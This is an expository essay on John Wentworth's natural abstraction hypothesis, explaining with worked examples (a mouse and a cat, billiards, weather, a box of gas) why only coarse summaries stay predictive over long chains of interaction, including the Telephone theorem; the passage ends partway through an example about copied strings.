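# Why predicting distant parts of an environment favours high-level summaries over fine detail

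## The argument and the terms it uses

An abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that an agent uses to make predictions. Animals, people and computer programs all use abstractions, but it is an open question whether different agents should arrive at similar ones. One argument that they should is that much of what an agent needs to predict is many steps of interaction away from what it observes, and over that distance only a few coarse facts about a thing still have a predictable effect.

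The AI safety researchers Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) illustrate the argument in *Natural Abstractions* with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse doesn't need to track how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon swamps the small effects of these movements and they never affect the mouse "in a way the mouse could predict". It does need to track the cat's position and direction of movement, because their effects are more stable. The researchers add that the same would hold for many goals other than escaping the cat.

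The argument comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want). He has published posts on abstraction since 2019. He began by asking what an agent is, and by 2020 he was asking whether AI systems would learn human concepts such as "tree". Jenner, Lang and Chan set out his views, checked their account with him, and then criticised several of those views.

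The argument concerns what an observer with partial knowledge can predict. It would be false as a claim about causation, because fine details can affect distant things. A moving hair stirs the air, and in principle some trace of that reaches the mouse. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, grants that the flap of a butterfly's wings may alter the path of a hurricane, but points out that a forecaster who does not know how all the other butterflies are flapping cannot use that one flap to predict the path.

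In the example of the mouse and the cat, the cat is the *system*, the part of the world that the mouse summarises, and the cat's location a moment from now is the *target*. *Fine detail* means the full low-level state of the system, down to hairs or atoms. A *summary* is any function of the fine detail that keeps some information and discards the rest. An agent's *prediction goal* is the set of targets it needs to predict to get what it wants. *Distant* means separated by many intermediate steps of interaction, in space, time or cause, so a gap of a few thousandths of a millimetre on a computer chip can count as distant.

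### The five premises

1. A mind smaller than the world must discard most of the world's detail.
2. For a given target, some summaries are far better than others.
3. Distant parts of the world affect each other predictably only through a few stable, coarse variables.
4. So agents with different goals mostly need to predict through the same variables.
5. So those agents form similar abstractions.

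Premises 4 and 5 are inferences, and each needs an unstated assumption. Premise 4 follows from premise 3 only if the things agents care about usually lie far from the systems they observe, which is not true of an agent whose goal depends on nearby detail. Premise 5 follows from premise 4 only if agents who need the same information also store it in recognisably the same form. Premise 3 combines two claims, that fine detail stops mattering with distance and that what remains is small and simple. If only the first were true, two agents with limited memory could keep different pieces of what remains.

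Jenner, Lang and Chan are unsure about much the same question. They consider it clear that most possible abstractions are useless and that no reasonable system would learn them, but they are less sure how much the abstractions of different systems overlap.

### Why detail has to go, and why it matters which

Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2, and a computer running a program is enough to show both. At the lowest level, more electrons move through the chips than anyone could track. An engineer can ignore nearly all of that detail, track only the voltages at various points, and usually predict the machine's behaviour almost as well. She can then ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised circuit that performs logical operations.

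Premise 1 concerns how much a model can hold. A model that represented every electron would need at least as many distinguishable states as the electrons themselves have, but whoever holds the model is a small part of the same world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes this a defining condition of real agents, which "must rely on models that fit within the modeled environment". Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) illustrates the constraint with a street map of New York, since a sheet of paper has no space for the position of every atom in the streets. The one exception he allows is a world with enough symmetry to have a short description that leaves nothing out, though he doubts that this applies to most real systems.

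Even an agent with ample memory would run out of time on a large enough problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues point out in *The Value of Abstraction* that learning about an environment and planning in it both become exponentially harder as the problem grows. For example, twenty on-off switches have about a million joint settings, and forty have about a trillion.

None of this determines which details an agent should drop, which is the subject of premise 2. Someone could summarise the computer by recording the position of one electron in every million. That record might take up as much space as the list of voltages, but it would be nearly useless for predicting what appears on the screen.

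A summary can be good even if it sometimes leads to wrong predictions. In *What is Abstraction?* (2019), Wentworth describes a few transistors that an engineer treats as a NAND gate, a circuit whose output is off only when both of its inputs are on. This description treats 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as the same zero, and noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output. Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" when the details it omits turn out to matter. A reader of one of Wentworth's later posts brought up row hammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips their bits. Anyone who models the memory purely as ones and zeros will fail to predict these flips. Premise 2 allows for such failures, since it requires only that some summaries do much better than others.

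### How to measure what a summary keeps

Four notions from probability and information theory make "better" precise, and the cat and the mouse can serve for all of them.

**Mutual information** is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Suppose the cat is equally likely to come round the left or the right side of a cupboard, and the mouse hears a rustle that comes from the correct side nine times in ten. Before the rustle, the mouse's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the two sides have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the uncertainty left over is

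−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The mutual information between the rustle and the cat's side is the difference, about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the rustle came from a random side. Mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation is needed to extract the information. If a program scrambles messages by a rule that never gives two messages the same result, the mutual information between a message and its scrambled version is as high as it can be, even if recovering the original would take far too long to be feasible.

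Two variables are **conditionally independent** given a third if, once you know the third, knowing one of them doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose a second mouse listens from elsewhere in the room and also hears the correct side nine times in ten, with errors unrelated to the first mouse's. The two mice hear the same side with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So if the first mouse hears the left, the chance that the second hears the left rises from 0.5 to 0.82. But for an onlooker who can see that the cat is on the left, that chance is 0.9 whatever the first mouse heard, because what the two mice hear is related only through the cat's side.

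*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives an example from electronics. Given a short summary of how a resistor behaves (voltage equals current times resistance), the motions of its molecules are independent of the molecules in a distant part of the circuit.

A **sufficient statistic** is a summary from which one can predict a given target as well as from the full detail. It is *minimal* if one can drop nothing more without predicting worse. Suppose the cat leaps by pushing off with four legs, each push is independently weak or strong with equal chance, and each strong push adds the same amount to the length of the leap. The fine detail is then one of 16 equally likely patterns, or 4 bits. The number of strong pushes has only five possible values and amounts to about 2.03 bits, but one can predict the length of the leap from it as well as from the whole pattern.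 The number together with the state of the left foreleg is also sufficient, but not minimal. Knowing only whether the number is odd or even is not sufficient.

The general method is to group all the detailed states that give the same probabilities for the target, and to keep only which group the actual state belongs to. Wentworth follows this method in his early formal definition, where he fixes a set of questions about a system and keeps only the information that affects the probabilities of the answers. The result depends on the questions. For example, the number of strong pushes is no longer enough to predict which paw will leave the deepest print.

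A **Markov chain** is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Suppose the mouse that heard the rustle signals to a second mouse which side the cat is on, and the second signals to a third. Each receiving mouse reads the signal correctly nine times in ten and otherwise takes it to mean the opposite side. The table shows what happens to the message at each step.

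| Position in the line | Chance of having the right side | Mutual information with the cat's side |
|---|---|---|
| First mouse | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| Second mouse | 0.82 | 0.32 bits |
| Third mouse | 0.756 | 0.20 bits |

Mutual information with the starting point never increases along a Markov chain. It falls because of errors at each step; if every mouse heard and read perfectly, the full bit would travel any distance. Wentworth's Telephone theorem describes what information is left when the chain is very long.

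### Information that matters far away

These definitions expose a gap in premise 2. A summary is good or bad relative to a target, so anyone who can choose the targets after seeing the summary can make it look good. Wentworth noticed this problem in his own first definition. If the questions are whichever ones a summary answers, then anything is an abstraction of anything, which he calls "not a very useful definition".

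A reader of that post made a related point with the example of two friends whose only aim is to maximise the number of DNA strings that have a prime MD5 hash. A hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from a piece of data. For these two friends, whether the hash is prime is the right summary of a DNA string. Another participant replied that writing DNA as a string in a four-letter alphabet is useful for a very wide variety of goals, while the hash is useful only for a narrow set. That answer is fair if there is some way to tell a wide set of goals from a narrow one without listing every goal an agent might have.

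Wentworth chose the targets by distance. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), he describes abstraction as keeping the information about a system that is relevant to things far away and throwing out the rest. His example is a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Someone planning the Los Angeles end can ignore the details of the route through the Bay Area, except for the choice of highway for the middle leg and the rough time of arrival there. A driver might add the fuel left in the tank, but the list stays short however many side streets the Bay Area has.

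In symbols, let X be the fine detail of the system and f(X) a summary of it. The summary is an abstraction in Wentworth's sense if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for every variable Y that is not near X. The summary is thus a sufficient statistic, with everything far away as its target. Taking the minimal one gives the smallest summary that will do. Nearby variables do not count as targets, and the planner may average over them: to judge how one turning in San Francisco bears on Los Angeles, it is enough to assume typical choices at the other turnings.

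Planning requires more than prediction, because a planner needs to know what would happen if she acted differently. Wentworth therefore adds a causal version of the condition. Any two Bay Area routes that reach the same highway at the same hour must have the same effect on the rest of the trip. The traveller can plan to reach the highway by noon and choose the streets later only if this condition holds.

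The formula does not fix what counts as "near", which varies with the application. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth explained "far away" using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that the two can interact only through it. A series of these blankets can surround the cat, each enclosing the one before, like spheres of increasing size. Influence from the cat has to cross them in order, so they form a Markov chain. The blankets give a meaning to "further out", but their number does not measure distance, because they can be drawn tightly or loosely packed.

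### The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis

Wentworth's Natural Abstraction Hypothesis is the broader claim that the world has small summaries of what matters far away, and that many kinds of mind learn the same ones. He split the hypothesis into three parts in 2021.

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can represent the information that is relevant far away.
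- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The dimensions of a summary are the separate numbers needed to write it down. Wentworth's example in the interview is a water bottle, which contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles. Because the bottle is solid, six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. The interviewer objected that one also needs to know whether the lid is open. Wentworth agreed and said this would add at most six more numbers.

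Abstractability is close to premise 3 and convergence to premise 5. Human-compatibility adds that people are among the agents that converge, and this part bears on Wentworth's question about AI. If all three parts are true, AI systems of many designs will learn roughly the concepts that people have, which he thinks would make alignment dramatically simpler. None of the three corresponds to premise 4, which is about differences in what agents want, while convergence is about differences in how their minds work. Two agents built to the same design could still find different summaries useful.

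Jenner, Lang and Chan divide the hypothesis another way. Their Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Their Redundant Information Hypothesis is that such abstractions are functions of redundant information, information that one can recover from many separate parts of a system. A person could accept the first hypothesis and still think redundancy is the wrong way to describe these abstractions mathematically.

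Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He hoped to prove theorems about convergence, but expected to need experiments to learn which theorems to look for. Two years later, Jenner, Lang and Chan found that no theorem yet implied any form of universality, and that the existing theorems did not show that the summaries are small. They still thought there was substantial evidence for many of the key claims, most of it from intuition and worked examples.

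## Why fine detail stops helping a distant predictor

In *Natural Abstractions*, the mouse can ignore the cat's hairs because noise washes out their effects. This can mean that a detail has no effect far away, or only that it has no effect that a limited observer could predict. The argument has to rest on the second, weaker claim, because small details can affect distant events, as the example of the butterfly and the hurricane showed.

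### Influence and predictable influence

A detail *influences* a distant target if changing only that detail would have changed the target. It has *predictable influence* if learning the detail changes the probabilities an observer assigns to the target's possible outcomes, given whatever else she knows.

Wentworth gives an example in which one variable strongly influences another but, on its own, provides no information about it. Someone tosses two coins out of sight and announces only whether they match. Turning over the first coin would always change the announcement, but seeing that coin doesn't help an observer guess the announcement, because the second coin is equally likely to match it or not. The mutual information between the first coin and the announcement is therefore zero. If the observer already knows how the second coin fell, seeing the first tells her what the announcement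 will be, which gives her one bit of information.

In an intermediate case, the observer knows that the second coin is weighted to land heads nine times in ten. Seeing the first coin then lets the observer predict the announcement correctly nine times in ten, and provides about 0.53 bits of information, as much as the rustle gave the mouse. The first coin has the same influence in all these cases, but the observer knows different amounts about the coin's surroundings.

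The butterfly that may redirect a hurricane is like the first coin, and the other butterflies are like the second. Van Aken makes a similar distinction in *Chaos and cause*, arguing that whether a butterfly's wings can trigger a hurricane depends on whether one takes the perspective of physics or of human agency.

### Where the information goes

In classical mechanics, the exact state of an isolated system at one moment determines its exact state at every other moment, past or future. Anyone who knew the final state exactly could in principle work out the starting state, so the system's evolution destroys no information. Details are lost only to observers, who are limited in what they can measure or compute.

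Wentworth explains the limits on measurement by noting that an exact position has infinitely many digits, while a measurement gives only the first few. As a chaotic system evolves, later and later digits determine its large-scale behaviour. The observer's original measurement still constrains the later state, but it constrains only a combination of leading digits and trailing ones she can't see. This doesn't tell her the leading digits, just as knowing that two coins match doesn't tell her how either one fell.

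Something similar happens in a gas, where collisions create correlations between molecules that started out statistically independent. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) therefore rejects the idea that collisions shuffle the molecules until each is independent of the rest. Information about how single molecules were moving ends up in relations among many of them, so an observer who examines only a few at a time won't find it.

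Limits on computation can hide information even from someone with perfect measurements. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random string, say 256 bits, into a much longer one. Anyone who has the short string can reproduce the whole output. If the generator is good, no feasible program can distinguish the output from coin tosses without the short string. A few unknown bits can therefore make many others useless. For example, if someone mixes a long message with the output, nobody who lacks the short string can read it. As with the scrambled messages, mutual information doesn't measure this loss.

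The exact state may not exist. Givental (2026) argues in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* that its endless digits belong to the mathematical model and have no counterpart in matter. He points out that the size of his desk in metres has no meaning beyond 35 decimal places, because physicists expect the notion of length to break down at around 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck scale. If he is right, determinism is an idealisation, and some of the digits that would decide the distant future don't exist. The argument about abstraction holds either way, because an observer can't use digits that she can't measure.

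### How a small error grows

In a chaotic system, small differences between two states grow exponentially. Wentworth demonstrates this on an idealised billiard table, where balls roll without friction and bounce without losing energy. Balls of radius R stand in a line, spaced at equal distances L. A player shoots along the line, but her aim is off by a small angle Δθ.

1. The first ball travels the distance L and arrives off-centre by about LΔθ.
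2. Because the contact is off-centre, the ball it hits departs at the wrong angle. The error is now about (L/2R)Δθ.
3. That ball travels on to the next one, and the same geometry multiplies the error by L/2R again. After n collisions the error is about (L/2R)ⁿΔθ.

If the balls stand ten ball-widths apart, each collision multiplies the error by ten, a rate invented for this example. A sideways error of one nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre, then grows to a micrometre after three collisions, a millimetre after six and ten centimetres after eight. A pool ball is less than six centimetres wide, so by then the player can't tell which ball will hit which. Predicting each further collision requires another digit of precision, so measuring her shot a thousand times more precisely would gain her only three more collisions.

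Givental's simulation suggests that a factor of ten is not too high. He simulated a point-like ball on a square table four metres across, with a round obstacle of radius one metre in the middle, and ran it twice from the same start. For the second run, he increased the obstacle's radius by 10⁻³⁵ metres. The two paths visibly separated between the 29th and 30th bounces off the obstacle, which took less than nine seconds at 20 metres per second. The gap between the paths therefore grew by a factor of roughly 15 with each of those bounces. Givental notes that friction would have stopped a real ball by then.

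A growing error makes a prediction less useful only if it grows relative to the scale of what is being predicted. A reader of Wentworth's account gave the example of a colony of about 1,000 cells, counted to within 1 per cent, that doubles every hour. After ten hours the error has grown from about 10 cells to about 10,240, but the colony has grown to about 1,024,000, so the count is still good to 1 per cent. Rescaling a quantity in this way doesn't change its mutual information with anything else. On the billiard table, however, the error grows while the table stays the same size. Once the error is as large as the table, a prediction of the ball's position is no better than a guess.

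The cells are a safe case only because the reader treated the doubling time as known. If the hourly growth factor were uncertain by 1 per cent, that uncertainty alone would produce a relative error of about 10 per cent after ten hours, and the error would keep growing.

### An electron's pull, and the weather

In his 1978 paper *Regular and Irregular Motion*, the physicist Michael Berry gave a famous example of how small an influence can matter. He calculated how many collisions it would take for the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe to make a gas molecule's path unpredictable.

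Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, repeats the calculation for a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy. The butterfly moves a wing weighing a hundredth of a gram through one centimetre. This changes its gravitational pull, which alters the angle of an air molecule's first collision on Earth by about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. Palmer treats air molecules as hard spheres with a radius of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres that travel about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions. Each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's direction by the ratio of these lengths, about 1,000. After about 30 collisions, the error has grown by a factor of 10⁹⁰ and the molecule's direction is completely uncertain.

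For the electron at the edge of the visible universe, Palmer gives about 50 collisions, and Hammett, in a teaching note on chaos, gives about 60. A molecule of air collides roughly once every nanosecond, so either number of collisions would take less than a ten-millionth of a second.

A body so far away pulls on neighbouring molecules almost equally, and a pull that moves them all together doesn't change how they collide. The calculation should therefore use the difference in pull between one molecule and the next. For the butterfly, that difference is smaller than the pull itself by a factor of about 10²⁹. Because the effect grows by a factor of 1,000 with each collision, this correction delays the result by only about ten collisions.

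Berry applied the same reasoning to billiards, where the disturbance is the gravity of people near the table. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* reports that their positions matter after six or seven collisions, while *Can Your Gravitational Pull Affect Your Game of Pool?* puts the number at nine. A rough calculation gives a similar number. A 70-kilogram person standing a metre away would pull a frictionless ball sideways by a little over two nanometres in one second. If each collision multiplied that displacement by ten, it would exceed 20 centimetres after eight.

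These calculations treat molecules as idealised spheres, whereas real molecules obey quantum mechanics. They are still strong evidence against the stronger reading of "washed out", because within the model an electron billions of light years away changes where a molecule goes. They are equally good evidence that nobody could exploit such an influence, because predicting the molecule's path would require knowing the position of every other electron at a comparable distance, along with everything nearer. Palmer adds that the task would be absurd even for a supercomputer, because the molecule's direction after 100 collisions would depend on the motion of electrons in the computer's own chips.

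On the billiard table, better measurement always allows prediction a little further ahead. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that this can fail for fluids that move on many scales at once, as the atmosphere does. If the small motions contain enough of the energy, prediction can have a fixed time limit that no reduction in the initial error extends.

Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors spread quickly from the smallest scales to those above them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an error takes eight days to spread from ordinary storms to the largest weather patterns, four days to reach the storms from the scale below, two days to reach that scale from the next one down, and so on. A forecaster who measures ever finer scales gains eight days, then four, then two, then one, so the total never reaches sixteen days, however fine her instruments are.

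Lorenz estimated that the motions of individual cumulus clouds are predictable for about an hour, those of ordinary weather systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks. Palmer likewise says that molecular disturbances take a couple of weeks to make large-scale weather uncertain. So in weather, coarse features stay predictable longer than fine ones, as premise 3 requires.

Chaos can make coarse facts unpredictable too. A billiard ball's position is a coarse fact, yet it becomes unpredictable within a dozen collisions, while the total energy of the balls remains predictable. Hammett remarks that butterflies flapping their wings can't make it snow in New York in July, but they might move a rainy day from the 30th to the 28th. The mouse can rely on the cat's position only because the mouse is looking a short time ahead, over which the cat's position isn't chaotic.

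### A toy model of the cat

How quickly does a detail lose its value to the mouse? A simple model with invented numbers gives a feel for the rates. Suppose that some quantity, such as the cat's velocity, fluctuates around an average. Fresh disturbances keep pushing it about, while the effect of its present value fades with a *correlation time* T. The best prediction of its deviation from the average after a time t is then its present deviation multiplied by exp(−t/T). Variance is the average of the squared deviation, so the share of the variance that this prediction accounts for is the square of that factor:

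predictable share = exp(−2t/T).

Let T be 2 seconds for the motion of the cat's body and 0.05 seconds for the movement of a hair.

| Time ahead | Predictable share, body | Predictable share, hair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 s | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 s | 0.61 | 2 in a billion |
| 2 s | 0.14 | 2 in 10³⁵ |

Half a second ahead, the body's present motion still accounts for most of the variance, while the hair's accounts for practically none. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the body's present motion provides about 0.67 bits of information about its own future, and the hair's provides about 1.5 billionths of a bit. Even ten million independent hairs on the cat would provide only about 0.015 bits in total, and the mouse would have to observe every one of them.

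Even this overstates how much the hairs help the mouse. The model measures how well a hair's movement predicts the same hair's later movement, but the mouse needs to know where the cat will be. Sharper eyesight wouldn't help either, because the disturbances that ruin the prediction happen after the mouse looks.

The model assumes, through its two values of T, that coarse quantities have long correlation times and fine ones have short ones. Only measurements on real animals could support those values. Given them, a difference in persistence produces a much larger difference in predictability. The body's correlation time is 40 times as long as the hair's, but at half a second its predictable share is about 300 million times as large.

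A detail is worth tracking only if it carries information about the target over the time that matters. Its size doesn't appear in the formula. The colour of a hair is as small a detail as its movement, and it lasts for weeks, so the mouse could predict it easily. But the mouse can ignore the colour because it has no bearing on where the cat will go.

### A twitch before a pounce

A mouse predicting half a second ahead should pay attention to a twitch in a cat's haunch muscle, because the twitch comes just before the cat pounces. The toy model wrongly implies that the mouse should ignore the twitch because it is tiny and brief.

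Suppose that at a given moment the cat has a 10 per cent chance of pouncing within the next half-second. Suppose also that it twitches before 90 per cent of pounces and at 5 per cent of moments when no pounce follows. Watching for a twitch is then very useful to the mouse, because the chance of a pounce is about 67 per cent if it sees one and about 1 per cent if it doesn't.

The twitch matters because it is a sign that the cat is about to pounce, and whether the cat pounces makes a large and lasting difference to where it will be. The twitch's own effects vanish as fast as those of a moving hair. If the mouse already knew for certain that a pounce was coming, the twitch would add little or nothing. In terms of the definition, the cat's later position is roughly independent of the twitch given the pounce.

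"The cat is about to pounce" is a coarse fact, but a mouse may have to look closely at fine detail to learn it. A mouse that saw only a blurred outline of the cat would miss the warning. This is compatible with the claim that a coarse summary is enough for prediction, but it rules out ignoring everything small, because an observer may need fine detail to find out which coarse state the system is in.

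Living things and machines contain many mechanisms in which a small event reliably sets off a large one. A nerve signal moves a limb, and light pressure on a trigger fires a gun. Chaos also amplifies small differences, but it amplifies all of them at once, so an observer would need to know every one to predict the result. A trigger responds to one kind of small event and is unaffected by most others, so someone who sees a finger tighten on it can predict the shot without knowing anything about the surrounding air.

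### An opaque wall

A reader of Wentworth's work raised a different difficulty. If a brick wall stands six feet in front of him, he can ignore the pattern of colours on the far side when predicting the light that enters his eyes. But he found it odd to say that the wall wipes out this information because it is "noisy", when the ordinary word is "opaque". He asked whether a wall is noisier than air in any technical sense.

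Information can fail to get through even without noise. A messenger mouse that always signals "left", wherever the cat is, would make no random errors, but its signal would contain zero bits about the cat. A mouse that chose its signal by tossing a coin would convey just as little. Both cases are equivalent under the definition of an abstraction, so "noise" is a poor name for everything that blocks information.

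At the level of atoms, though, light falling on the far side of the wall does leave a trace. The bricks absorb it and turn it into heat, so a different pattern of colours would make the wall's atoms move slightly differently. But the atoms were already jostling at random, and nobody on the near side could pick out such a tiny change. Clear air passes most of the light on with its pattern intact. The wall is therefore a noisier channel for light than the air, even though a person looking at the wall sees nothing flicker.

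The wall also blocks some kinds of signal more than others. Low sounds pass through brick far better than light does, so a mouse behind the wall might hear the thud of a cat jumping down from a shelf, if its hearing extends that low. The mouse could learn from the thud that something heavy had landed and roughly when, but not the colour of the cat's fur.

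## What information survives a long chain of interactions

A brick wall lets the sound of a thud through but blocks the colour of a cat's fur. A signal from a distant part of the environment has to pass many such barriers in a row. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth compares this to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. The words usually arrive garbled, but the last player may still have a fair idea of how long the original message was. The theorem describes what someone at the far end of a very long line can still learn about the start.

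### Why long-range influence passes through layers

Each patch of the physical world directly affects only its immediate surroundings. When a cat lands on the floor, it moves the air next to it, which moves the air slightly further out, and so on until the sound reaches a mouse. Any influence between two distant places has to pass through everything between them, much as a message passes through each player in a game of Chinese whispers.

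We can draw the world as a graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Each arrow carries a message, the value of the variable at its tail. If we draw a closed line around the variables that describe a cat, the arrows that cross the line carry everything that passes between inside and outside. Given those messages, the two sides are conditionally independent, so the messages form a Markov blanket.

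Textbooks usually define the blanket of a variable as its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. If we draw a line around the variable and its effects, the arrows that cross it carry the values of exactly these variables. The other causes are included because their arrows to the effects cross the line.

A blanket can bound a region in time as well as in space. If someone closes a box at noon and opens it at one o'clock, what happens inside can affect the rest of the world only through the walls, or through the state of the contents when the box opens. The Markov chain that nested blankets form, starting from the source, can therefore run through time too.

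One reader of Wentworth's post suspected that the claim was empty. Any line through the graph is a blanket, so the claim seemed to be only that the two sides are independent except in the ways they are dependent. Wentworth replied that the claim has substance because a complete list of the channels between the two sides rules out every other interaction. An experiment can show that such a list is wrong.

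If players can consult each other's memories, a layer made up only of whispers is not a Markov blanket, and the theorem applies only if the layers include those memories. Another reader's objection overlooks this. The reader notes that in ordinary conversation, a listener who misses a word can ask for it again, even a week later, and people sometimes recover an idea they had lost. Information then seems to vanish from one layer and return in a later one, which would contradict the theorem, but the word was in the speaker's memory the whole time.

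Information can also survive passing through many layers. A third reader pointed out that starlight seems to cross light-years in one hop, and that a photograph of the star can then preserve the image for another century in a second hop. Wentworth answered that both journeys have many steps, since the light might have hit something at any point and the photograph might have faded in any year. The journeys feel like single hops because almost nothing went wrong at any step.

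### A message in two parts

Suppose the players pass on a message of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They copy one bit, the *exact bit*, without error. The other, the *fragile bit*, flips with probability 0.05 at each step.

After one step, the fragile bit is right with probability 0.95 and wrong with probability 0.05, a difference of 0.9. Each further step multiplies this difference by 0.9, because a flip can spoil a correct bit but can also repair a wrong one. The probability that the fragile bit is wrong after n steps is therefore

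(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/2.

| Steps | Chance that the fragile bit is wrong | Information from the fragile bit | Information from the whole message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 bits | 1.71 bits |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.09 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.01 bits | 1.01 bits |
| 50 | 0.497 | 0.00002 bits | 1.00002 bits |

After 50 steps the fragile bit is practically useless, although it looks fairly reliable between neighbouring players, who agree on it 95 per cent of the time. The exact bit is still as reliable as it was at the start. Wentworth concludes that information behaves almost as if it were all or nothing over a long distance, because anything that is not preserved nearly perfectly at each step is gone by the end.

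### The theorem and its proof

Let M₀ be the source and Mₙ the layer n steps away. Someone who sees Mₙ can assign a probability to each possible state of the source, and these probabilities make up her *posterior*, P(M₀ | Mₙ). Wentworth outlined the argument, and Jenner, Lang and Chan turned it into a formal proof, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never increases as n grows, because each layer depends on the source only through the layer before it.
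2. Mutual information can't fall below zero.
3. A quantity that never rises and can't fall below zero must level off, provided it was finite to begin with. Far enough along the chain, all the losses still to come add up to less than any amount one cares to name.
4. The information lost between two layers measures how much their posteriors differ. If hardly any information remains to be lost, the posteriors at all later layers nearly agree.
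5. The posterior therefore settles towards a limit.

The fourth step carries most of the weight, and it has an exact form. For any two layers k steps apart,

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊ₖ) = the average of D( P(M₀ | Mₙ) ‖ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊ₖ) ).

Here I is mutual information and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero only when the two are the same.

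Lang had earlier proved the case in which a step loses nothing at all. In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, he shows that two neighbouring layers have equal mutual information with the source if and only if they give the same posterior with probability 1. Take the source and the first two layers. Because they form a chain, the probability of all three together is P(M₀ | M₁) × P(M₁, M₂). If the second layer has lost nothing, seeing the first layer as well wouldn't help an observer, so the same probability also equals P(M₀ | M₂) × P(M₁, M₂). Dividing both by the common factor gives

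P(M₀ | M₁) = P(M₀ | M₂)

for every pair of messages that can occur together. The later proof also covers chains that go on losing smaller and smaller amounts for ever.

Wentworth calls the equality between layers, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), a *deterministic constraint*. Here fₙ is the function that turns a layer into its posterior. If every player in the game preserved the number of words in the message exactly, that number would be a constraint of this kind.

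The layers don't have to look alike for information to survive. Wentworth imagines measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Suppose each layer of air were reliably 2 degrees cooler than the one inside it. The tenth layer would be 20 degrees cooler than the toaster, but an observer who knew the rule could add the 20 degrees back and lose no information. She does lose information to small air currents, which she can't predict and so can't correct for.

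The word "deterministic" can mislead, because the equality may never hold exactly at any finite distance. In the two-part message, the player who receives the message after 50 steps should assign a probability of about 0.5026 to the fragile bit being right, and the next player should assign about 0.5023. The posteriors of successive players get closer at every step but never become equal, and only the exact bit obeys a constraint that holds at each step.

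### A box of gas

Wentworth's main example from physics is an isolated box of gas. The layers of the chain are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Collisions rapidly amplify quantum uncertainty about the molecules' motion, so most details of the first snapshot soon stop being useful for predicting later ones. But the energy of the gas, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are the same in every snapshot, so they remain useful however much time passes.

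Physicists describe a gas by these quantities or by others that they can calculate from them. For an ideal gas, temperature, pressure and volume would do equally well. Wentworth says the same of temperature, density and pressure, but this isn't quite right, because any two of those determine the third and all three together leave the size of the box unknown.

Which quantities persist depends on the box. The walls of a perfectly smooth spherical box can only push molecules towards its centre, so a gas that started out swirling would keep its total angular momentum for ever. Wentworth allows for such cases, since any other constraint found on the molecules' motion would belong on the list of what persists.

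The example depends on randomness entering along the way. Without it, an isolated classical gas would destroy no information. The theorem would still hold for that gas, but the surviving "constraint" would be the entire fine detail. The loss of detail has to come from noise and chaos. The theorem describes what remains afterwards, but doesn't show that detail is lost.

Replacing the exact snapshots with blurred ones doesn't avoid the problem, because the digits that a blurred snapshot omits still influence what happens later. These digits can carry information from earlier snapshots to later ones that the blurred snapshots in between don't contain. The blurred snapshots would therefore not form a Markov chain, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

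Another alignment researcher, who reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, used the gas to explain why different agents might end up with the same abstraction. An agent without enough precision and computing power to follow every collision can predict a molecule's velocity after a long time only as a bell curve whose width depends on the average energy. For nitrogen at room temperature, the forecast for the velocity in any one direction is zero, give or take about 300 metres per second. A somewhat better instrument or a faster computer wouldn't narrow that range, because nothing short of simulating the whole gas improves on knowing the energy. Even an agent far more intelligent than any person would therefore have to use energy or something equivalent to it.

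The gas in a box is about as favourable an example as the argument could have, because conservation of energy is a law of physics. No law conserves the width of a window or the shape of a tree, and the reviewer regarded the step from energy to concepts like these as a hope that nobody had yet justified. Even the gas's energy stays constant only while the box is isolated. Heat leaks through the walls of a real box, so the gas eventually reaches room temperature, however hot it was at the start.

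### Copies of a piece of string

Information can also survive when no single step preserves it exactly. In Wentworth's example, someone starts with a piece of string, cuts two new pieces to match its length, and throws the original away. Each cut has a small, independent random error with standard deviation (typical size) σ. She then does the same with each new piece, and so on, so after n rounds she has 2ⁿ strings.

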